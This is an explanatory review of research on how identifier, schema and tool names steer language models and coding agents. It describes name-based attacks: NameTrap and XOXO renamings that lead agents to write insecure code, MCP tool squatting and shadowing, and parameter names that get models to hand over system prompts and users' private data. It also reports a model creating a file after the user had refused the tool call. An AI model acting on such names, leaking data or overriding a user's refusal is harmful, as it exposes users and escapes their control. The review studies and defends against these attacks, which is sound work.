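Many developers don't force the model to follow a format. *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (Verma, 2026) examines systems that state the schema in the prompt, check the finished answer and ask the model to try again if the check fails. In tests of nine models, 1,126 of 3,997 attempts failed, but Verma's classifier attributed none of the failures mainly to a missing field. Models evidently tend to write the requested keys even when nothing forces them to, so a key's wording could affect the value the model writes for it in these systems too.

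### A full sentence as a field name

In the schema-key experiment, Le tested seven open models on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and Math500, a harder set. Each answer had a reasoning field followed by a field for the final answer. The reasoning field's key was either `steps` or the full sentence asking for step-by-step reasoning.

The key appears in both the prompt's copy of the schema and the schema that the software enforces. Le tested putting the sentence in neither place, only in the enforced key, only in the prompt, and in both. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K for each case.

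| Model | Neither | Enforced key only | Prompt only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 75.1% | 79.4% | 77.6% | 73.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 81.3% | 89.1% | 84.2% | 88.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 63.4% | 69.8% | 77.0% | 76.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 87.6% | 89.8% | 88.9% | 91.1% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 9.4% | 15.4% | 13.7% | 23.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 60.5% | 48.5% | 63.5% | 68.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.5% | 76.4% | 82.2% | 82.8% |

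Changing only the enforced key raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy by 7.8 percentage points and lowered Llama-3.2-3B's by 12. Five models improved and two got worse, and the 95% confidence intervals exclude zero for all seven.

The two losses may come partly from a mismatch. When only the enforced key changes, the prompt describes a field called `steps`, but the software makes the model write a different name. With the sentence in both places, Llama-3.2-3B got its best score, and six of the seven models did better than with `steps` in both. But a mismatch isn't always harmful, because every model did at least slightly better with the sentence only in the prompt, which also creates a mismatch.

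Le measures how the two places combine with an interaction score:

$$\Delta_{\text{int}} = R_{\text{both}} - R_{\text{prompt}} - R_{\text{key}} + R_{\text{neither}}$$

A score of 0 means the two effects add up. For Llama-3.2-3B, the score was 68.5 − 63.5 − 48.5 + 60.5 = 17 points, so putting the sentence in both places worked much better than its separate effects would predict. For Qwen2.5-3B, the score was −8.9. Either change alone helped that model, but it did slightly worse with both than with neither.

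The evidence from Math500 is weaker. The enforced key had a statistically clear effect on only two models, and it harmed both. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's score fell from 41.8% to 24.0%, although the same key had helped it on GSM8K.

Even that gain on GSM8K depended on how the models chose each token. In the main runs, they always chose the most probable allowed token. When Le let them choose more randomly, the DeepSeek model's 6.4-point gain became a 13.4-point loss, while the effects on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.2-3B stayed about the same size.

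Le also works out when a better key would remain better under constrained decoding. Let $P_k$ be the distribution of what the model would write after key $k$ if it were free to write anything, and $Q_k$ the distribution once the software removes invalid tokens. For a score between 0 and 1, the expected scores under the two distributions can differ by at most

$$B_k = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2} D_{\text{KL}}(Q_k \,\|\, P_k)}$$

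where $D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the constraint moves the distribution. Suppose the long key is 10 points better without the constraint, and the bound is 3 points for each key. Then the long key must still be at least 4 points better with it. Le didn't measure these quantities in the experiments, so the analysis doesn't explain why the models reacted so differently.

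The largest limitation is that programmers would not normally give a field such a name. The experiment is good evidence that models can respond to an instruction written as a key, but weak evidence about ordinary names. It also lacks a control for length and oddness, such as an equally long key about something irrelevant.

### Ordinary field names

*Bad Schemas could break your LLM Structured Outputs* (2024), a blog post from Instructor, a library for structured output, reports that accuracy on GSM8K rose from 4.5% to 95% after two field names were changed. `potential_final_choices` became `potential_final_answers`, and `final_choice` became `answer`.

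In the example given, the model correctly worked out that a team had 100 girls. It listed the possible choices as 60, 100, 80 and 120, then wrote 2 in `final_choice` because 100 was second in the list. The model had misunderstood what the field was for, so the name was acting as a semantic signal rather than a directive one. The mistake is reasonable, since a "choice" from a list can mean the number of the option.

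The 4.5% figure is also doubtful. In another table in the same post, a schema with the same fields scores 87.5% or 95%, depending on the output mode. The example still illustrates how a short name can ruin a score without functioning as a command.

Adding a field can affect accuracy more than renaming one. Accuracy was about 33% when the schema had only an `answer` field, and 92% to 94% when a reasoning field came before it. The extra field let the model work through the problem before answering.

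### Descriptions that override a prompt

A schema can also contain a description of each field. In *Your Prompt Is Not the Only Prompt*, Lin (2026) tested how much these descriptions influence a model when they contradict the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions. Models sorted 48 short workplace messages into four categories, such as messages that give a conclusion followed by a reason. The categories had nonsense labels such as `tomil` and `varek`, so a model could learn their meanings only from the definitions.

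Lin put the correct definitions in the system prompt. In the conflict test, the schema's descriptions paired the same definitions with the wrong labels. The table shows average accuracy over five runs with the models' reasoning modes off.

| Model | Correct prompt only | Correct prompt, wrong descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 89.6% | 86.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.3% | 93.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 73.3% |
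| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 52.5% | 7.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 83.8% | 65.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 100% | 93.3% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 7.1%, well below the 25% expected from guessing, which means it mostly followed the wrong descriptions. GPT-4.1's and GPT-5.4's scores barely changed. GPT-5.5 fell to 75.8% even with reasoning turned on.

These results concern descriptions, which state explicitly what a category means. They don't test the effect of names, because Lin chose nonsense labels to remove any information a name could carry. A comparable test of names would keep the correct definitions in the prompt and give the categories misleading labels, such as `reason_first` for messages that begin with the conclusion. Names might well have a smaller effect, because they contain less text. The study used only one small classification task, and Lin's further tests with several fields found no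 reliable effect of where the definitions were placed.

The conflict test does show that a developer's prompt doesn't automatically outweigh text elsewhere in a request. Coding agents receive a lot of such text. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Paixão, Tavares and colleagues (2026) studied 1,886 releases of five coding agents and recorded the first request each release sent to its model. For three of the agents, tool definitions took up the most space in the latest request.

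### A prefix that led agents to add passwords

In June 2026, Jonathan Eicher and Rafael Irgolič of the research group Antimemetic AI tested whether ordinary-looking function names could influence a whole project. AE Studio's *AICRAFT Program* cites their experiment as direct support for the idea that content in a codebase can steer agents independently of the system prompt.

The agents built a document management service, then extended it twice. A fresh agent did each step with only the existing code as context. The two extension requests were the same in every run, and the experimenters varied only the prefix on the first four function names. They tested `secure_`, `safe_`, `energetic_`, `lazy_` and `unsafe_`, along with a control condition, with three runs of each.

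In all three `secure_` runs, the agents added password fields and hashed the passwords with bcrypt, a standard way to store passwords so that they are hard to recover. The task never mentioned logins, and the agents did this in none of the other 15 runs. Other prefixes also seemed to affect the design. Agents that saw `safe_` created their own system of error types, and those that saw `energetic_` wrote code that did more work in the background.

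The agents also copied the prefix into new names. After seeing `secure_create_user`, for example, one invented `secure_upload_document`. Agents generally dropped the prefix in new, separate parts of the project, but they kept `energetic_` in two of its three runs. The agents may have copied prefixes because programmers are supposed to follow a project's naming conventions, and not because of what the prefixes mean.

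How likely is the password result to be chance? Suppose that the prefix made no difference, and that three of the 18 runs would have included password hashing anyway. The number of ways to choose three runs from 18 is

$$\binom{18}{3} = \frac{18 \times 17 \times 16}{3 \times 2 \times 1} = 816$$

Only one of these 816 choices consists of the three `secure_` runs, so the probability is about 0.12%. The calculation counts runs rather than the experiment's 54 separate tasks because the three steps of a run share the same code.

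This calculation assumes that the researchers decided to count password hashing before they saw the results. They appear to have noticed it in the finished code, which has many features that could cluster by chance. A cluster in any of the six conditions would have stood out, which raises the probability for one feature to 6 in 816, or 1 in 136. If the researchers could have noticed 20 unrelated features, each present in three runs, the chance that at least one would have all three runs in the same condition is about 14%.

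The effect is probably real, because password hashing is the sort of feature someone might have predicted from the prefix `secure_` beforehand. The same cluster under `lazy_` would have been much less convincing. But three runs can't show how reliable the effect is, since three successes out of three are compatible with a true rate as low as about 30%. The researchers also have an interest in the outcome, as their Manifund funding proposal, *Emergent misalignment and memetic replication in multi agent codebases*, sets out plans to steer agents through the names, comments and other text in a codebase.

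The result also doesn't show that the prefix made the service more secure. The researchers counted features and didn't look for vulnerabilities, and storing passwords gives attackers something to steal. Even a direct request for security doesn't guarantee it. In *SecureForge*, Liu, Einstein and colleagues (2026) asked models to write secure code and listed the weaknesses to avoid. The models still produced vulnerable code 20.1% of the time on average, according to *Custom Prompts for Safer Code*, an article about the study.

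A larger version of the prefix experiment could borrow its design from *Precedent or Intent?* (2026), which examines whether coding agents follow existing code or explicit guidance. That study keeps the task and hidden tests the same and varies only the guidance, using pairs of options chosen in advance, such as `project_id` and `projectId`. Researchers could likewise choose password hashing in advance and run each prefix many times to measure the prefix's effect reliably.

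### When a function's name contradicts the request

A model can also follow a name instead of the written specification. In *A Deep Dive Into Large Language Model Code Generation Mistakes*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 and Qwen2.5-Coder 2,268 programming questions in Python and Java. They attributed 4.44% of the models' mistakes to misleading function signatures, in which the function's name suggested a different task from the one described.

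In one question, the function had to remove from a list every element that appears more than once. Given 1, 2, 2, 3, it should return 1, 3. But the function was called `remove_duplicates`, which normally means keeping one copy of each element, and GPT-4 wrote code that would return 1, 2, 3. After the researchers renamed it `removeALLElementsOccurMoreThanOnce`, GPT-4 wrote the correct code.

The success after renaming is good evidence that the name mattered, but it doesn't show that the old name alone caused the mistake. The new name repeats the requirement and may have helped by making it more prominent. Testing a name with no meaning would have separated these explanations. Two parts of the request also conflicted, so a person might have hesitated too, or asked which was right.

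The 4.44% figure can't show how often a misleading name makes a model fail despite a clear specification. It counts only cases where the model failed, and it depends on how many badly named functions the question sets contain. Problems with the specification's wording accounted for far more of the mistakes, at 56.19%. These models are now two years old, and newer ones may handle such conflicts better.

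Leaving a function's signature (its name and parameters) out of the request would probably do more harm than good. *The Impact of Prompt Programming on Function-Level Code Generation* (2024) found that including a signature generally reduced errors, particularly those from passing the wrong number or order of arguments. When code written from a signature failed, the cause was more often a misunderstanding of what the function should do.

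### Instruction or strong expectation

Calling a name an instruction suggests that the model treats it as a request. Le's long key fits that description because it is worded as a request and tells the model nothing new about the mathematics. But the key may instead work by making worked steps more likely, since in the text models learn from, a heading for worked steps is usually followed by them. Le describes the effect this way, as a shift in the probabilities of what comes next.

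Expectations about what code usually does are a more natural explanation for the results with ordinary names. Software whose functions begin with `secure_` often has logins, and a function called `secure_create_user` might well need a password. An agent that adds one may be fitting the code to the kind of project it thinks it is working on, rather than treating the prefix as an order. Likewise, `remove_duplicates` has a usual meaning in programming, and GPT-4 wrote the code that normally goes with it.

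Models can apply such expectations without being told to. *Variable names provide priors* (2026) describes an experiment in which five models predicted numbers from tables with either meaningful or anonymous variable names. Telling the models that the names carried meaning changed $R^2$, a measure of how much variation the predictions explain, by less than 0.002, apparently because the models were already using the names as evidence.

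Neither explanation covers every case. *The Value Axis* (2026) gives examples from models trained to prefer particular words. Researchers asked one of these models to solve a problem about divisors using a given word in its identifier names. The model wrote shorter code with fewer comments when given "keyboard", which it had learned to prefer, than when given "harmonica". Neither word is an instruction to write short code or evidence about divisors. These are selected examples from specially trained models, so they show only that a name can affect behaviour in this way, not that it often does.

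One way to test the `secure_` result would be to tell the agent that Secure is the name of the company that owns the project. This would explain the prefix without telling the agent what to build. If the agent stopped adding passwords, it had probably been using the prefix as evidence about the project. If it kept adding them, the word would be influencing the code more directly, and explaining names to agents would be a poor defence against someone who chose them maliciously.

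Until someone runs such a test, "strong expectation" describes the effect of ordinary names better than "instruction" does. Some keys do contain an instruction, and developers have good reason to review those as part of the prompt.

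## Attacks that use only names

In the prefix experiment, `secure_` apparently led agents to add a protection nobody had requested. An attacker could instead try to choose names that lead an agent to leave a protection out. With tools, a copied name can also send a call to the wrong program, and a parameter's name can prompt an agent to hand over private information.

### Why defences against prompt injection miss names

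In a prompt injection, an attacker places an instruction in something the agent will read, such as a web page or a project's documentation. A common defence is to train the model to follow instructions only from its developers and the user, and to treat everything else as data. A misleading name gets past this defence because it contains no command. The agent correctly treats the file as data, then uses the names in it to work out what the code is for. Programmers usually want this, since new code should follow the conventions of the code around it.

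Ordinary code checks don't catch these names either. Renaming doesn't change how the program behaves, so it still passes its tests, and a reviewer may mistake the change for routine cleanup.

### NameTrap

Chang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *NameTrap*, tested whether new names in a public Python file could lead coding agents to write a particular security flaw. Their imagined attacker can publish the file but has no control over the agent, the model or the developer's request. They targeted four classes of flaw:

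- command injection, where outside text can run as an operating-system command
- cross-site scripting, where a web page can run an attacker's script
- weak cryptography
- unsafe deserialization, where loading saved data can run code hidden in it.

The files came from 31 popular GitHub projects. The researchers deleted lines that scanners had flagged for one of these flaws, then asked the agent to write the missing code. The attacker's names made the insecure choice look normal and safe in that codebase. The altered files contained no instructions and no flawed code.

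In the main comparison, all six agents ran Qwen-3.5-27B-AWQ-4bit, an open model with 27 billion parameters, compressed to use less memory. The table shows how often scanners found the targeted flaw in code they could analyse.

| Agent | Neutral names | Random names | Attacker's names |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | 13.1% | 17.7% | 30.8% |
| Claude Code | 5.0% | 10.0% | 25.0% |
| Codex | 3.9% | 7.1% | 24.7% |
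| mini-swe-agent | 8.0% | 5.6% | 26.7% |
| Aider | 8.0% | 20.0% | 56.0% |
| OpenHands | 1.3% | 10.4% | 23.4% |
| Average | 6.6% | 11.8% | 31.1% |

The attacker's names had the largest effect on every agent. Aider raises the average, but even without Aider, the attacker's names led to the flaw in 26.1% of cases, compared with 6.3% for neutral names.

Chang and colleagues also tested ten models in three of the agents. The success rate averaged 22.3% across the 30 combinations and ranged from 5% for GPT-5.4-mini in OpenCode to 75% for Gemma-4-31B in the same agent. In Codex, Gemma's rate was 11.8%, so the risk depends on the agent as well as the model. The ten models didn't include the largest ones from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, which may respond differently.

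Unsafe deserialization was the easiest flaw to cause, at 28.2% on average, and cross-site scripting was the hardest, at 11.9%. Chang and colleagues suggest this is because unsafe deserialization takes only one ordinary library call, while cross-site scripting requires the agent to omit a protection that is standard in web code.

### How much of the effect comes from the names

The original files have a reported flaw rate of 0% because the researchers kept a file only if the agent completed it ten times without producing the targeted flaw. A file on which the agent produces the flaw in 10% of attempts would still pass this screening about 35% of the time, since $0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$. The agent would probably have produced flaws on some of the original files in a retest.

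Neutral renaming is therefore a fairer baseline. Measured against it, the effect of the attacker's names is about 24 percentage points instead of 31. The 6.6% under neutral names may include both flaws that the original files would have produced on a second test and flaws caused by losing good names.

The researchers also selected the altered files, but in the opposite direction, keeping a renamed version only after it had produced the flaw in a trial run. They describe no such selection for the neutral or random names. All the versions came from the same files, so differences in risk between files can't explain the gap, but choosing the most effective of several sets of names may explain part of it. A real attacker would make the same choice, so 31.1% is a reasonable estimate of how reliably a prepared file works, but it overstates the average effect of such names. Selecting neutral names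 in the same way would give a better comparison.

The figure also excludes files for which no set of names worked. For OpenCode, the ten models together yielded 67 altered files, about seven per model. Each model had started with 200 candidates, but the safety screening had already removed some of them.

The test favours the attacker in two other ways. The agent always fills a gap where a flagged line was removed, so insecure code already fit there. An attack also counts as successful if a scanner reports the flaw, even if nobody could exploit it. For instance, an outdated hash function is dangerous for storing passwords but may be harmless for spotting duplicate files.

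### Reminders, other models and scanners

Adding a sentence that reminded the agents to avoid security flaws lowered the average rate over the 30 combinations only from 22.3% to 19.2%. The rate fell in 13 combinations and rose in 15, so the reminder may have had no consistent effect. This makes sense if the names had led the model to treat the insecure choice as safe, because the reminder would then not rule it out. Writing the request in Traditional Chinese changed the average more, raising it to 27.7%.

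An attacker usually won't know which model a victim uses. Chang and colleagues therefore tested command injection by preparing files with one model and giving them to another. In 171 of 261 pairings, the second model wrote vulnerable code at least once. However, they had screened the original files separately for each model, so the second model might have written some of these flaws even without the renaming.

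Seven code analysers, three of them based on AI, found none of the targeted flaws in the altered files, because the flaws don't exist until the agent writes them. The study counted an attack as successful only if one of two widely available scanners, Bandit or Semgrep, reported the flaw in the finished code. A team that ran both scanners on its agent's output would therefore have caught every flaw the study counted. It would still miss any flaws that neither scanner can detect, which the study couldn't count.

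### XOXO, the forerunner

*XOXO* (Štorek, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier attack that used a malicious colleague instead of a public file. Coding assistants automatically copy nearby code into the model's prompt, whoever wrote it, so a colleague can influence what the assistant suggests to others by renaming something in a shared project.

The researchers showed that renaming one setting in a web application changed the database search that GitHub Copilot suggested. The original suggestion was safe, but the new one was open to SQL injection, in which text typed by a visitor can run as a database command. They reported the problem to GitHub and believe the company has since fixed this case.

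They also tested eight models on a small set of security tasks, using only those where the model had originally written secure, working code. Renaming made the models write working but vulnerable code in 52% of these cases on average, including 50% for GPT-4.1 and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The attack used software to search for names that would cause a failure, which took more than 4,000 queries per task for those two models. As with the earlier attacks on code models, these rates are therefore weak evidence about the effect of ordinary bad names. In the cases the researchers examined, the vulnerable code looked reasonable but lacked a check that the secure version had.

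When Chang and colleagues ran XOXO on NameTrap's four classes of flaw, it succeeded only 2.1% of the time, but they limited it to 200 queries, far fewer than it had used in its own security tests. The comparison suggests that choosing names for their meaning is much more efficient than searching for harmful ones, but not that XOXO fails when it has enough queries.

### Copied and colliding tool names

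A misleading name in source code can only influence what the agent writes, whereas a tool's name also determines which program runs. Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard introduced by Anthropic. In MCP, programs called servers offer tools. The application that runs the agent, such as a code editor, is called the host, and it gives the model a combined list of tools from several servers.

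The forms of tool squatting in the threat catalogue *MCP-38* (2026) include names that resemble a trusted tool's name, names that exactly match that of a tool on another server, and names spelled with characters that look like ordinary letters. *Securing GenAI Multi-Agent Systems Against Tool Squatting* (2025) uses the term more broadly, for any deceptive presentation of a tool, including a false description.

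Identical names can cause trouble even if every server is honest. *Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes two cases. In a namespace collision, two equally trusted servers offer a tool with the same name, so the host can't determine which one the model is calling. In tool shadowing, a less trusted server offers a tool under a name that a more trusted server already uses, such as `delete_file`. Checking each server separately reveals neither problem, because the conflict arises only when the host combines their tool lists.

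In *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, Li and Gao (2025) tested four hosts with two servers that offered tools of the same name. In Cursor, a widely used code editor, the model could choose the tool on either server, but the editor always ran the one listed first, in an order set by the user's configuration file. Cursor added each server's name to the tool names that the model saw, but ignored the server name when it made the call.

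The model had chosen correctly, so a more capable model would not have prevented the mistake. The tests date from 2025, and Li and Gao reported the problem to the affected companies.

When the model itself chooses a squatter's tool, it is harder to tell whether the name caused the choice, because attackers typically combine a copied name with a persuasive description. One attack in Guo, Liu and colleagues' *MCPXKIT* (2025) pairs an identical name with a claim that the original tool is out of date.

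*Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* (2026) gave five models a choice between two email tools that differed in one parameter name. When the name of one tool's recipient parameter suggested an internal ID, the models chose that tool 1% to 10% of the time. When the name was a near-synonym of the original, they chose it 35% to 51% of the time. A single parameter name can therefore almost rule a tool out. But an attacker can't normally rename a competitor's parameters, so the experiment shows how sensitive tool choice is to names but isn't an attack.

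### Parameter names that draw out information

Embrace The Red's *MCP* shows that a tool's parameter names enter the model's prompt as soon as the user enables the tool. Because an agent uses these names to decide what to supply, the tool's owner can request private information without writing an instruction.

Pearcy (2025), in *Exploiting MCP Tool Parameters*, used parameter names to extract information through a tool that adds two numbers. He gave the tool extra parameters named after the information he wanted and left its description as "Add two numbers". Claude 3.7 Sonnet, running in Anthropic's desktop application, filled them with the conversation so far, the inputs and outputs of other tools, and its system prompt. The tool's code could then send all of this to an outside server. The system prompt closely resembled published versions, so the model probably copied the real text rather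 than inventing it.

Examples from HiddenLayer, a security company, are direct evidence that parameter names alone can lead a model to disclose information. They come without success rates, and Pearcy warns that the responses varied. In one variation, which was an ordinary prompt injection, he also added an instruction to the description, and the model created a file after the user had refused the tool call.

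McCauley, Kan and Bonner (2025), in *Beyond MCP*, obtained system prompts from several more models, including GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4. They put fake function definitions in the user's message and in several cases explicitly told the model to call the function, so their results don't isolate the effect of names.

*Oops!... I Parsed It Again* (2026) reports an attack on newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5. The researchers republished ten tools with one extra field each. The models sent the user's email address, which appeared only in the task, through that field in 133 of 150 attempts. A safety classifier stopped the other 17, all requests to Opus. The attacker also wrote the descriptions but kept them harmless, so the extra field was probably the main cause of the leaks.

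The attack also relied on two versions of a tool having the same name. A security check looked up the approved version by name, but the program that ran the call used the attacker's version. Because the approved version allowed undeclared fields, the check let the extra field through.

Models also disclose too much when nobody is attacking them. In *ArguShield*, Fu and Fu (2026) gave four recent models 120 tasks in travel, shopping and healthcare. The models often put unnecessary personal details in broad or optional fields, such as notes. The average rate of unauthorised disclosure was 84% on everyday tasks and 76% on tasks with stricter privacy limits. A test of malicious parameter names therefore needs a comparison tool with an innocent extra field, just as NameTrap needed neutral names. Pearcy's examples don't include one.

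Attacks through tool descriptions are a separate problem from attacks through names, although researchers often group them together. Li and Gao wrote a description with instructions to read a private key file and include its contents in a call to an addition tool. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro followed malicious descriptions in most trials. Separating instructions from data is at least aimed at this kind of attack, because the description contains a command. *ContextLeak* (2026) describes an intermediate case, in which the tool's name and description together make private information seem necessary for a correct result but don't directly order the agent to provide it.

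### Defences for identity and for meaning

To stop an attack that copies a tool's name, a host has to determine which tool the name refers to, which it can do without understanding the name. The simplest method is to include the server's name in the tool's full name, so that two servers' `send_email` tools remain distinct. The host must then use the full name when it runs the call, which Cursor failed to do. Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues (2026) found in *MCP-DPT* that existing defences concentrate on tools and leave gaps in hosts and in the registries where users find servers.

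Signatures offer stronger protection. *ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025) proposes that providers sign each tool's complete definition, including its name, description, parameters and version. The host checks the signature before it shows the tool to the user or the model, and asks for approval again if the definition changes. An impostor can copy the tool's name but can't produce the provider's signature without the private key. The host still needs a reliable way to learn which key belongs to which provider.

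An account name is a weaker guarantee because its owner can change. Li and Gao found 212 server listings whose GitHub accounts had been deleted, leaving the names available for others to register. Another 304 depended on redirects from old account names that someone else could claim. In either case, an attacker could take over a name that users already trusted.

The host cannot tell from any of this whether a name is misleading or a parameter is reasonable. A correctly signed tool can still request too much, and a file like NameTrap's could come from a genuine account. *COPEX* (2026) describes a guard model that examines tool definitions before the agent sees them. The guard model is instructed to look for names that impersonate well-known tools and for parameter descriptions that request credentials.

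Pearcy recommends blocking tools with unused parameters. This would have blocked his addition tool, but a host can't inspect the code of a tool that runs on someone else's server.

Checking what the agent produces may be more practical. Chang and colleagues recommend scanning all generated code before a developer accepts it, and recording which outside files influenced each edit. For tool calls, Fu and Fu's system checks where each value came from, whether the task needs it, and whether the tool should receive it. It then sends the value, withholds it or asks the user.

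This lowered unauthorised disclosure to 9% on everyday tasks and 6% on the stricter ones. Tasks succeeded about 97% of the time if the user approved every request, and about 93% if the user refused them all. Telling the models to protect privacy also reduced disclosure, but success on everyday tasks fell from 97% to about 75%. The user's approval was simulated, so the study doesn't show whether real people would notice an unreasonable request.

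Changing the model itself has worked less well against XOXO, which still succeeded more than 87% of the time after Štorek and colleagues trained models on examples of the attack. Another option is to hide the original names from the model by replacing them with canonical ones. This would remove any false meaning from a tool's name, but the model would still see a parameter for private information unless the software renamed it too.

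## Training methods and interface designs that reduce dependence on names

### Warnings and training on anonymous code

The easiest remedy is a warning in the prompt. NameTrap's security reminder had little consistent effect, but it didn't mention names. Shen and colleagues tried two more specific prompts, separately and together, on the summarising task. One included examples of renamed code with correct summaries. The other warned the model that the names might be altered and asked it to replace them with anonymous ones before answering.

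The prompts barely changed the scores for code with its original names, but they raised several scores for code with misleading names. Without the prompts, GPT-3.5-turbo scored 12.8 on ROUGE-L when the names were misleading. The best prompt raised the score close to 14.1, the model's score with near-synonyms. No prompt raised it to 15.0, the model's score on anonymous code, even though one asked the model to anonymise the code first. The misleading names were still in the prompt, so they may have continued to influence the summaries.

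The researchers also trained three smaller models to summarise code, using original code, anonymous code or an even mixture of the two. The table gives ROUGE-L scores.

| Model | Training code | Original names | Anonymous | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | Original | 19.5 | 13.8 | 9.8 |
| | Anonymous | 18.5 | 15.8 | 13.8 |
| | Mixed | 19.3 | 15.9 | 10.4 |
| CodeT5 | Original | 22.6 | 16.8 | 11.7 |
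| | Anonymous | 20.9 | 19.2 | 15.0 |
| | Mixed | 22.7 | 19.3 | 12.3 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | Original | 22.2 | 13.6 | 12.3 |
| | Anonymous | 20.7 | 17.9 | 16.0 |
| | Mixed | 21.3 | 17.8 | 13.2 |

Training only on anonymous code raised scores by 3 to 4 points under misleading names but lowered them by 1 to 2 points on code with good names. Training on a mixture of half anonymous code and half code with good names kept most of the original performance and helped just as much with anonymous names. It added less than one point under misleading names, because relying on names still works for half of the training data.

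Even the larger gains don't show that the models learned to reject misleading names. Anonymous training raised DeepSeek-Coder's score by 3.6 points under misleading names and by 4.2 under anonymous ones, so the gap between the two grew slightly. The model got better at working without informative names, but misleading names still lowered its score more than anonymous ones did.

### Function masking

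Tool lists suit this kind of training better than code does, because a description can still explain a tool after its name has gone. Lin, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Hammer*, introduced function masking for models small enough to run on a user's own device. They distinguish three ways in which names cause errors:

- A function name can mean something new. The model may have learned `fetch_data` as a database query, while the current tool of that name calls an outside service.
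- A parameter can keep its name but change its format. `timeout` may have been a number of seconds in training and now require text such as "10s".
- The naming style can differ from the one in the training data, for example by using capital letters instead of underscores to separate words.

Function masking changes each training example in four steps:

1. Replace the function names with random strings.
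2. Do the same with the parameter names.
3. Randomise the default values and add them to the parameter descriptions.
4. Put the same random strings into the correct answer.

Masking might turn `get_order_total(order_id, include_tax)` into `qv8(k2, m7)`. The model can then find the right tool only by reading the descriptions. In this example, `include_tax` has no description, so nothing explains what `m7` does after masking. Masking therefore needs complete descriptions.

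Lin and colleagues also added 7,500 examples in which the right tool was missing and the correct answer was to call no tool. Training without these examples had made the models too likely to call an unsuitable tool.

The fairest test of the method compares two models built on DeepSeek-Coder and trained on the same public dataset. Salesforce trained xLAM-7B-fc on the ordinary names, while Lin and colleagues trained theirs with masking and their extra examples. The table gives F1 scores for choosing the right function.

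| Benchmark | xLAM-7B-fc | With Hammer's training |
|---|---|---|
| API-Bank, level 1 | 90.1 | 83.5 |
| API-Bank, level 2 | 72.5 | 69.2 |
| Tool-Alpaca | 67.3 | 83.8 |
| Seal-Tools | 79.0 | 97.0 |
| Nexus Raven | 54.1 | 93.8 |

The average rose from 72.6 to 85.4, although the score fell on both levels of API-Bank. This comparison can't separate the effect of masking from that of the extra examples. A smaller experiment isolates masking by varying the share of masked examples while training a model on Seal-Tools. More masking slowed learning on Seal-Tools but improved results on API-Bank, which the model hadn't trained on, so masking helps with new tools but gives up some performance with familiar ones.

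### From varied tool lists to consistent choices

In *AgentRobustBench*, Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained a three-billion-parameter model on 16 kinds of altered example, including misleading tool names, reworded descriptions and duplicate tools. They borrowed the idea from robotics, where engineers vary the conditions in a simulator so that a robot can cope with the real world. Accuracy on unaltered tasks was 64.3%, about the same as the 63.8% from ordinary training. The new training closed about 27% of the accuracy gap caused by misleading information about tools, and a similar share of the gap caused by run-time errors, which the training examples hadn't included.

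Tajdini and colleagues argue that varied training rewards the model separately for each tool list and never requires it to make the same choice when two lists offer equivalent tools. A model can therefore succeed on every training list by learning a collection of shortcuts, which fail when a list changes in a new way. Their method, Cross-Interface Policy Regularization (CIPR), adds a penalty for inconsistent choices.

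CIPR first replaces all tool and parameter names with canonical names, both in the tool list and wherever the conversation mentions them. Descriptions, types and argument values stay the same. It then builds an altered copy of the list by giving every tool a worse twin, assigning new numbers and shuffling the order:

```text
original     forecast(city, date)

canonical    function_01(arg_01, arg_02)

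altered      function_73(arg_01, arg_02)    twin, marked "deprecated"
             function_42(arg_02, arg_01)    the original tool
```

A twin may be described as deprecated or slower, or it may lack a parameter the task needs. Because the software made both lists, it can identify `function_01` and `function_42` as the same tool.

At each point where the model could call a tool, the software records the probability of every choice, including making no call. Let $p(a)$ be the probability of choice $a$ with the canonical list and $p'(a)$ its probability with the altered one. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence

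$$D_{\text{KL}}(p' \,\|\, p) = \sum_a p'(a)\log\frac{p'(a)}{p(a)}$$

Suppose the model calls the forecast tool with probability 0.9 under the canonical list and makes no call with probability 0.1. If these probabilities become 0.6 and 0.4 after renumbering, the penalty is $0.6\ln(0.6/0.9) + 0.4\ln(0.4/0.1) \approx 0.31$. If they don't change, the penalty is 0.

CIPR applies this penalty in two ways. The rescoring term takes one response, changes only the tool numbers in it and in the prompt, and compares the choices at each step. This works because the reasoning in the response remains valid. The twins make a difference to the reasoning, however, since the model now has a worse alternative to reject. For the rollout term, the model therefore writes four fresh responses under each list, and the software compares the average probabilities. The full training objective is

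$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda_1\,\text{KL}_{\text{rescore}} + \lambda_2\,\text{KL}_{\text{rollout}}$$

where $L_{\text{task}}$ measures how well the model does the task, and $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the weight of each penalty. The task term is essential, because a model that never called any tool would be perfectly consistent.

Training keeps the canonical choices fixed as a reference and adjusts only the choices under the altered list. A twin has a reference probability of zero, which would make the divergence infinite, so the software replaces the zero with a tiny positive number. Any probability the model gives to a twin then adds a large penalty.

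When people use the trained model, an adapter translates the real names into canonical ones and translates the model's calls back, so the tools don't change.

### How much CIPR helps

Tajdini and colleagues tested the method on 2,501 function-calling questions. In the hardest versions, the familiar name belonged to a worse tool. For example, `religion.get_origin` cost $0.21 per call, while the equivalent `religion.get_origin_1` cost $0.01. In one version the user asked for a cheap or fast option, and in another the user only asked the agent to describe the tools' properties before choosing.

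The table gives the share of fully correct calls. "Standard" means reinforcement learning on ordinary tool lists, and "varied" means training on the altered lists without the consistency penalty.

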